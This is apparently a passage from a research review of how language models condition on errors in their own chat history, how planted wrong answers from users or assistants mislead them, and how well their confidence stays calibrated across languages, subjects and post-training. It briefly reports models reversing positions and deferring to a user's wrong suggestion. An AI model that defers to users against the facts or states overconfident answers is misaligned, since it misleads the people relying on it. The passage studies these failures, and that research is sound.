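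Accuracy per turn fell as the chat went on. The growing length of the prefix or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, so that only length could reduce accuracy, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all without reasoning, were almost perfect at turn 100. But as the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell steadily, as it did in smaller models.

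Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and describe it as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". Larger models handled length better than smaller ones, but they did not handle errors in the history any better.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't become less accurate, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps still became less accurate as the error rate rose, so writing out the steps wasn't enough by itself to prevent the decline. Asking Gemma 3 to recheck its previous total helped in early turns, but the extra text filled its context window sooner.

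### Why reasoning helps in one test and not the other

Wrong totals did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning, but a wrong draft cut the accuracy of one of these models, Qwen3 32B, by 24 points on AIME 2025. The difference must come largely from the tasks. An old total is a bare number, and the chat format removed the reasoning behind the model's earlier replies. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers. They also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to continue patterns in its context.

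In the draft experiments, the prompt contained a complete worked solution and told the model to go through it. Some of the draft's steps could be right, so ignoring it entirely would waste useful work. Contest problems also have many plausible wrong approaches, whereas adding two numbers has few. Reasoning seems to protect a model from old mistakes it doesn't need to read, but less from a mistaken argument it has to evaluate. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is only plausible.

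### Mistakes in real conversations

Experiments with invented histories show how wrong answers in the context affect the next answer, but models might react differently to mistakes they made themselves. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) followed 18 models through conversations about videos. The models dropped a wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, 44.4% after giving it twice in a row and 23.5% after giving it four or more times.

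Difficult questions could produce a similar pattern without any influence from the history. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of dropping a wrong answer on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, regardless of what it said before. The overall rate of dropping a wrong answer would fall from 60% after one wrong answer to 38% after two, because most of the remaining questions would be hard ones. *The Cost of Conversation* acknowledges this problem and edits the histories in separate tests to isolate the effect of the history.

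A more direct test is to hide the source of an error. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined cases where a model used an old value after the user had updated it. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, masking the old value in the history fixed 17 of 28 such errors, so the old text caused many of them. The test covers only this kind of error.

The harm also depends on the instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with two kinds of message history, one containing the model's own earlier messages and the other containing the correct ones. With light prompts, the replies were about equally similar to the reference answers with either history. With one very detailed prompt, the models began to send bare acknowledgements when the history contained their own messages, but not when it contained the correct ones. Each acknowledgement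 made the next more likely.

### Good prediction or bad answers?

A text predictor should assign a higher probability to mistakes when the author has already made some. Suppose 90% of authors get 95% of their answers right, and the other 10% get only half right. Before any answers appear, the predictor should give the next one a 90.5% chance of being right. This falls to 71% after one wrong answer and 54% after two. If an author has answered B to the same question ten times, the next answer will almost certainly be B as well, just as a sentence repeating in a loop will usually repeat again.

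A 99% probability for B can therefore be a well-calibrated forecast of the text even if B is false. If a user has asked an assistant for the truth, the same prediction is an overconfident error. The model's purpose determines which standard applies, but evidence could show whether models really make this kind of inference about the author.

In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had CodeGen, a family of base models for code, complete 100,000 Python functions from public projects, sampling with top-p at 0.95. When the code above used an undefined name, 26% of the 2-billion-parameter model's completions did too, nearly eight times the rate after other code. Other kinds of error were between 8 and 215 times as likely when the code above contained the same kind. Even so, about three quarters of the completions with undefined names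 followed code that had none.

Programmers also repeat their own habits, so an accurate predictor should show some increase. The dataset includes the functions the programmers wrote, so the same calculation could be done for them, but Ding and colleagues report the increase only for generated code. If the programmers' rates rose as much as the model's, the model would be predicting well, and if they rose much less, its increase would be too large.

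Another test changes who made the mistake. If a model infers that the assistant is careless, the assistant's errors should matter more than the user's. The results in *Pigeonholing* are mixed. On controversial claims, three leading models reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user expressed it. But in all three small models that Nam and colleagues compared, one wrong suggestion from the user lowered average accuracy across six question sets more than one from the assistant. For Qwen3 4B, accuracy was 50.0% after the user's error and 58.8% after the assistant's. This second result looks more like deference to the user, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

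A model that infers carelessness from the wrong answers should make new mistakes of many kinds, while a model that copies them should repeat the same mistakes. The GPQA and Game of 24 results point to copying. The running-total results fit carelessness better, although irrelevant errors might also disrupt the calculation in some other way.

It is hard to explain by carelessness alone why GPT-OSS-20B still failed after it had correctly labeled the draft wrong. By then, the text read like the work of someone who had just found the mistake, so the expected accuracy should have risen. The draft seems to have interfered with the new solution. However, people can also stay anchored to a number they know is wrong, as Cheng and colleagues note, so a model of human text might reproduce some of this effect.

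A cleaner experiment would keep the errors fixed and change only who writes next, such as a teacher answering after a careless student. Comparing the continuations of base and post-trained models with those written by people would show how much of the effect is accurate prediction and how much remains after training to give correct answers.

### Training on planted mistakes

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models on questions with a wrong answer already in the prompt, rewarding only the correct answer. Compared with the same training on clean prompts, this raised accuracy by a relative 43% when the wrong answer came from the assistant and 60% when it came from the user.

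Training on clean prompts could make a model much easier to mislead. When the user made a wrong suggestion on ARC, this training lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy from 71.6% to 14.4%, whereas training with planted errors raised it to 91.5%. The benefit of training with planted errors varied a lot between tasks. When the errors came from the assistant, Qwen3 4B gained about 18 points on social reasoning but nothing on science and general knowledge.

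Some of the improvement might come from learning to reject whatever answer is in the prompt. After training with errors, Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8% on GPQA with a wrong answer planted three times. Without that training, it scored 13.6% with a clean prompt. Ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three would give 33%. Planting correct answers in the trained model's prompt would show whether it had learned this shortcut.

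The training helped less with a model's own mistakes. When the models made three attempts in a row at GPQA questions, using greedy decoding, Qwen3 4B scored 54.0% both before training and after training with errors. Gemma 2 2B was an exception, scoring 34.9% after training with errors and 26.8% after training on clean prompts. Nam and colleagues explain that their method preserves an ability that a misleading prompt would otherwise hide, but a model's own mistakes tend to occur on questions it can't solve anyway.

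Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to reuse correct drafts and start from scratch when given wrong ones, using 40,000 examples of each. With a wrong draft, the model's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. Both results are below its accuracy with no draft. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy when the draft was correct, so whether the training helps overall depends on how often drafts are right.

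Removing old mistakes from the prefix can improve later answers without new training. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept its running total accurate for longer when it saw only the most recent turns. This works because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns to compute the next one. Most conversations depend on more of their history. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the history with a verified summary of the task so far. This preserved accuracy, which collapsed within about 20 turns when the model saw the full history. An unverified summary could carry the same mistakes forward.

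## Can a model's confidence be trusted when the domain changes?

People often check a model's probabilities on one kind of question and then rely on them for another. A company might find that a model's English answers are right 95% of the time when its confidence is above 0.8, and use the same cut-off for Tamil. This works only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the differences:

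ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) · |*aₘ* − *cₘ*|,

where bin *m* contains *nₘ* of the *N* answers, *aₘ* is their accuracy and *cₘ* their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 600 history questions and 200 law questions, always with a confidence of 0.60 or 0.90:

| Confidence | History | Law | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 130 of 200 right (0.65) | 50 of 100 right (0.50) | 180 of 300 right (0.60) |
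| 0.90 | 380 of 400 right (0.95) | 70 of 100 right (0.70) | 450 of 500 right (0.90) |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The calibration error for law is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. When law and history are pooled, the error is zero because underconfidence in history cancels overconfidence in law. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives each domain equal weight because a pooled score would mostly reflect the easy domains and hide poor calibration in the hard ones.

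Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely has an expected calibration error (ECE) of exactly zero. In a bin of 100 answers at 70% confidence, chance alone moves the accuracy away from 70% by nearly four percentage points on average. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so many studies also report average confidence minus accuracy.

### Across languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early results. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that estimates of predictive uncertainty get worse when the data shift. Desai and Durrett (2020) found that pretrained transformers were reasonably calibrated within a domain but less so outside it.

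*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a more encouraging result from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned large language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were still accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question, and larger models were more accurate on these than smaller ones. But these models were trained specifically to judge their own knowledge, so the result doesn't show that ordinary next-token probabilities stay calibrated.

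Du and colleagues measured such a shift in 25 recent decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a decision, such as whether a request is harmful. The models, which have 26 to 57 billion parameters, answered the same questions in English and 13 other languages, so differences in the questions could not explain the results. For each model, the researchers also found the confidence threshold above which English answers were 95% accurate, and applied it to the other languages.

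| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell when the language changed, but only about half as much as accuracy did. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%.

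The average also hides large differences between tasks. Accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on reasoning questions, but on safety questions accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by only 1.3. Accuracy at sorting texts by topic barely changed, while accuracy at recognising toxic text fell by 37 points in Swahili.

Adjusting the softmax temperature separately for each language, using 500 labelled answers, lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. The temperature that worked for English made the models underconfident in other languages. Changing the temperature can't fix how the models rank answers by confidence, which had also got worse. AUROC, the chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 89.5% in English and 85.3% in Tamil on the same items. To reach 95% accuracy, the models could keep only 60% of their Tamil answers, compared with 85% in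 English.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that each of four open models had higher calibration error in low-resource languages, which have little training text. One model had an AUROC of 50.7% in these languages, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Whether a human or an AI translated a test affects how large the shift appears. When Du and colleagues compared human and AI translations of the same questions, the models scored higher on the AI version in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, scores fell from the English level by 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the AI one. The AI translations probably stay closer to the English wording, so a test built from them can make a model look more robust than it is.

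### Across subjects and levels of difficulty

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, if the questions used to set up the method come from the same distribution as the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the method across pairs of exam subjects. Under domain shift, the sets contained the right answer at a lower rate than the one chosen, and a version that accounts for the shift corrected this.

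A model's confidence can also change too little when questions on the same subject vary in difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 post-trained models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers could check these probabilities against official life tables.

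For the one-year range, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, while the stated one rose by only 46. When confidence changes less than accuracy, a model tends to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A new domain can therefore produce overconfidence just by making questions harder.

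The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The models wrote these probabilities out as text, and next-token probabilities can behave differently.

### Before and after post-training

Post-training often affects calibration more than a change of language does. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on the MMLU exam questions. They took each model's confidence from its next-token probabilities for the letters A to D. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

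| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right and had an error of 0.42, about the same as its share of wrong answers. This suggests that the model was almost certain of nearly every answer. Most of the increase in error came from the tuning, and the chat format added a little.

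The same format also affects how models judge an answer that is already in the prefix. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Depending on how they asked, confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Base models were also badly calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, with calibration errors from 0.17 to 0.52. Their good calibration therefore applies to the probabilities they assign to answers, but not to all their written statements of confidence.

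Instruction tuning can raise confidence even in languages that are missing from the tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* reports that in Yoruba, for example, confidence rose but accuracy did not. Across 42 languages, tuning Gemma 2 2B on one instruction dataset raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2% and its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.32. ECE rose much less for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.02 to 0.07. However, tuning slightly improved Mistral 7B's calibration on a harder test with up to ten options.

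Fine-tuning can also improve calibration, as it did in the decision models. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B was 2.8 points less accurate in other languages than in English but 0.2 points more confident, and its expected calibration error (ECE) outside English was 17.1%. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned it on the tasks with ordinary log loss, the ECE fell to about 10%. Label smoothing slightly widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, but by less than the paper's margin for noise, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the benefits that Huang and colleagues found.

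### When calibration of meanings emerges

Whether tuning damages calibration may depend on the loss it uses. Nakkiran and colleagues developed this explanation for answers that a model can phrase in many ways. They sample 50 responses to a question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 responses to "What is the capital of France?" mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

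A model's confidence in the meaning of its answers is provably perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction to that confidence can lower its log loss. But a language model can only make such a correction one token at a time, so it must estimate how likely each token is to lead to each answer.

Suppose half of a model's responses begin with "Paris" and half begin with "The", and 40% of those beginning with "The" go on to name Paris. The model then names Paris in 70% of its responses. To lower this to 60%, it should start with "Paris" 43% of the time and name Paris in 30% of the responses that start with "The". It can calculate this only if the 40% figure is available to it before it finishes the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the correction is simple to compute when the model has this information. They assume, but don't prove, that the model then learns the correction during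 training.

This leads to three predictions, which they tested in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and maths questions:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Nearly all of them were, including models with under a billion parameters.
- Training with a different kind of loss can break calibration. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a model fine-tuned on example responses with log loss stayed fairly well calibrated. The version that then learned from preferences between responses was significantly miscalibrated.
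- Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because the model doesn't know its answer in advance. On grade-school maths, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples.

The questions in one of the trivia sets were chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models, so difficulty alone doesn't necessarily ruin a base model's calibration. But these experiments are a weak test of calibration on unfamiliar prefixes, because the formats are familiar and each prompt includes five worked examples.

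Rewording is a milder change. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

### A very confident first token

Post-training also changes what a next-token probability means. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that predicts text should match how often people write "heads" after such a description, which may be more than 60%. A model that reports the probability should write 60%. A model rewarded for predicting the next toss correctly should always answer "heads", which is right 60% of the time, whereas answering "heads" only 60% of the time is right 52% of the time. The best policy for a model can therefore be to give an answer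 a probability near 1 even when the outcome is quite uncertain.

A high probability on the first token of a response can mean little. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) gave models grade-school maths problems and measured the probabilities of the first token, usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". They then forced each response to start with a particular token and let the model continue normally.

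| Model | Probability of the top opener | Accuracy with the top opener | Accuracy with the 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 65.3% | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 99.5% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

In the tuned Gemma model, the 20th most likely opener had a probability of about 3 in 10 million, yet it led to the right answer just as often as the top opener. The base model spread its probability more widely across openers, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top opener to 55.3% with the 20th. After post-training, the model favored its top openers much more strongly, but an opener's probability had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct.

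Reinforcement learning helps explain this. The most common opener appears in the largest number of successful responses, so training can reinforce it even when it didn't help, just as it can reinforce stray tokens. Kim and No saw the opener's probability rise during such training.

The 99.5% is the model's probability for the opener, which isn't an answer, so it isn't a miscalibrated forecast of the answer. It may even be an accurate forecast of how the model's own responses begin. But the entropy of the first token is almost useless for judging whether the model knows the answer.

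### The curse of ambiguity

Exam questions have one right answer, but many prefixes in ordinary text can continue in hundreds of ways. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show that the more ways there are, the harder the distribution is to learn. They analyse the final layer of a model when *k* tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. With a hidden state of *h* numbers and a vocabulary of *d* tokens, ambiguity causes four problems:

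- The number of prefixes whose distributions the layer can store is proportional to *hd*/*k*. A prefix with 100 possible next tokens takes up as much capacity as 100 prefixes with one each.
- The layer can represent every such distribution exactly only if *h* is at least 2*k*, even if the rest of the network is ideal. For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, the limit is 384 tokens.
- Learning takes longer. After a long training time *t*, the KL divergence from the truth is about *k*(*d* − *k*)/(*td*), which is nearly 100 times as large for 100 possible tokens as for one.
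- Training shows the model one sampled token at a time, not the whole distribution. This adds noise that is zero when only one token is possible and grows with *k*.

To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer on text generated from counts of three-word sequences, so they knew the true probabilities of the next word. Among prefixes that were equally common in training, predictions got worse as the number of plausible next words rose. The model consistently gave too much probability to words that never follow the prefix, so its entropy was too high. Larger hidden states improved predictions most for ambiguous prefixes, as the theory predicts.

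A comparison of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with the 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern in natural text. The larger model's predictions served as a proxy for the true next-token probabilities, and its entropy served as the measure of ambiguity. However, entropy can also be high where the larger model lacks knowledge, so some prefixes may have been obscure rather than ambiguous. Izzo's comparison of Pythia models with real next-token counts avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

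A base model can spread its probability too widely over ordinary prose even when its instruction-tuned version is far too confident in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy doesn't rise reliably after unfamiliar prefixes, so it isn't enough to detect them. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) states that a model's output distribution tends to become more uniform when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Random characters raised entropy in the experiments on gibberish, but repeated text and planted wrong answers lowered it. Models fine-tuned on biased data also gave their fallback answers to unfamiliar questions with high confidence.

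High entropy is also common after familiar prefixes. Ahdritz and colleagues compare "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one right continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. Uncertainty after the longer prefix is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. After the shorter one, it is mostly aleatoric, or inherent in the text. More training can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) links epistemic uncertainty to prompts outside the training distribution, so a detector of unfamiliar prefixes should measure this kind.

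Disagreement between separately trained copies of a model can distinguish uncertainty in the text from the model's own uncertainty. Suppose two copies each give the same two tokens a probability of 50%. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does each copy's prediction, so the uncertainty appears to be in the text. If one copy is certain of the first token and the other is certain of the second, the average still has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but all of it comes from disagreement. However, training many copies of a large model is very expensive, and copies that make the same mistake will agree.

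When a small base model was uncertain about the next token, Ahdritz and colleagues checked the entropy of a much larger model's prediction, for example using LLaMA 65B to check LLaMA 7B. If the larger model was confident, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the small model's internal activity to predict which tokens the larger model would be confident about.

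The entropies of the two models were strongly correlated, so a probe could do well just by estimating the small model's own entropy. To prevent this, the researchers trained separate probes on tokens where the small model's entropy was nearly the same. The probes still had an AUROC above 0.9 on new Wikipedia articles. Probes trained on Wikipedia scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code. The small model's internal activity therefore contained information about its lack of knowledge that wasn't in its entropy.

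If neither model knows a fact, both are uncertain, and the method wrongly attributes their uncertainty to the text. The tests used only ordinary writing and code, so they don't show whether the probes would recognise corrupted text or random tokens.

Another test by Ahdritz and colleagues doesn't need a larger model. It adds a possible continuation to the prefix and then repeats the prefix, as in "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway" followed by "Vänern is the largest lake in". A model that hasn't learned the fact should tend to copy "Norway", which lowers its entropy, but the entropy should stay higher if the model has learned many good continuations. This test worked better than chance, but models also copy repeated text for other reasons, which probably makes the signal noisier.

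### Where entropy fails

Suppose a model answers the same question four times. The table shows the entropy of the wording and of the meaning, estimated from those four answers.

| Answers | Entropy of wording (nats) | Entropy of meaning (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, in four wordings | 1.39 | 0 |
| Four different answers | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| One wrong answer, in the same words each time | 0 | 0 |

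Grouping answers by meaning removes the false alarm in the top row but doesn't reveal the consistent error in the bottom one. *Semantic Energy* (2025) identifies this as a basic limit of entropy, which compares a model's responses with its other possible responses, not with the facts. Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) notes that common uncertainty measures get much worse when the question is unclear, because different answers can then be reasonable.

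Looking at more than the average entropy can still improve detection. Suppose 19 tokens of an answer have an entropy of 0.1 nats each and the 20th, an invented name, has 3 nats. The average is only 0.25 nats, but the maximum stands out. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the two in a score:

CES = √(*F*(average entropy) · *F*(maximum entropy)),

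where *F*(*z*) is the share of tokens in known correct answers whose entropy is at most *z*. A score near 1 indicates a likely hallucination. They tested it with ten post-trained models on eight question-answering datasets. It detected hallucinations better than other methods that need only one response and the model's output probabilities, and about as well as methods that compare several responses. Even after they removed the difference in average entropy, the shape of the distribution still helped to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones.

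The method's guarantees assume that the entropies of successive tokens are independent, but in real text they are not. Under the same assumption, *F*(maximum entropy) averages *m*/(*m* + 1) for a correct answer of *m* tokens, or 0.99 for 100 tokens, so the maximum is most useful in short answers. A change of domain could also make the reference values wrong, since correct answers that allow many wordings would have higher entropy than those used to set up the score. Like any score based on high entropy, this one does not detect errors the model makes with full confidence.

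Internal signals do better than output probabilities in some direct comparisons. The probes detected missing knowledge that entropy did not reveal, and the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on internal activity worked better than the models' logits for choosing when to abstain. But both methods needed labelled examples, and may need new ones in a new domain.

Zucchet and colleagues measured familiarity more directly, by counting how many hidden states from 100,000 passages of training-like text were close to the hidden state after a given prefix. In the three-word experiment, where they knew the true frequencies, this count was higher for prefixes the model had seen more often. It can therefore help separate rare prefixes from ambiguous ones, which entropy alone can't do. But both OLMo models made almost identical predictions after some prefixes with low counts, because they could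 copy the next token from earlier in the text. A detector based on these counts would flag such prefixes as unfamiliar even though the predictions were probably good.
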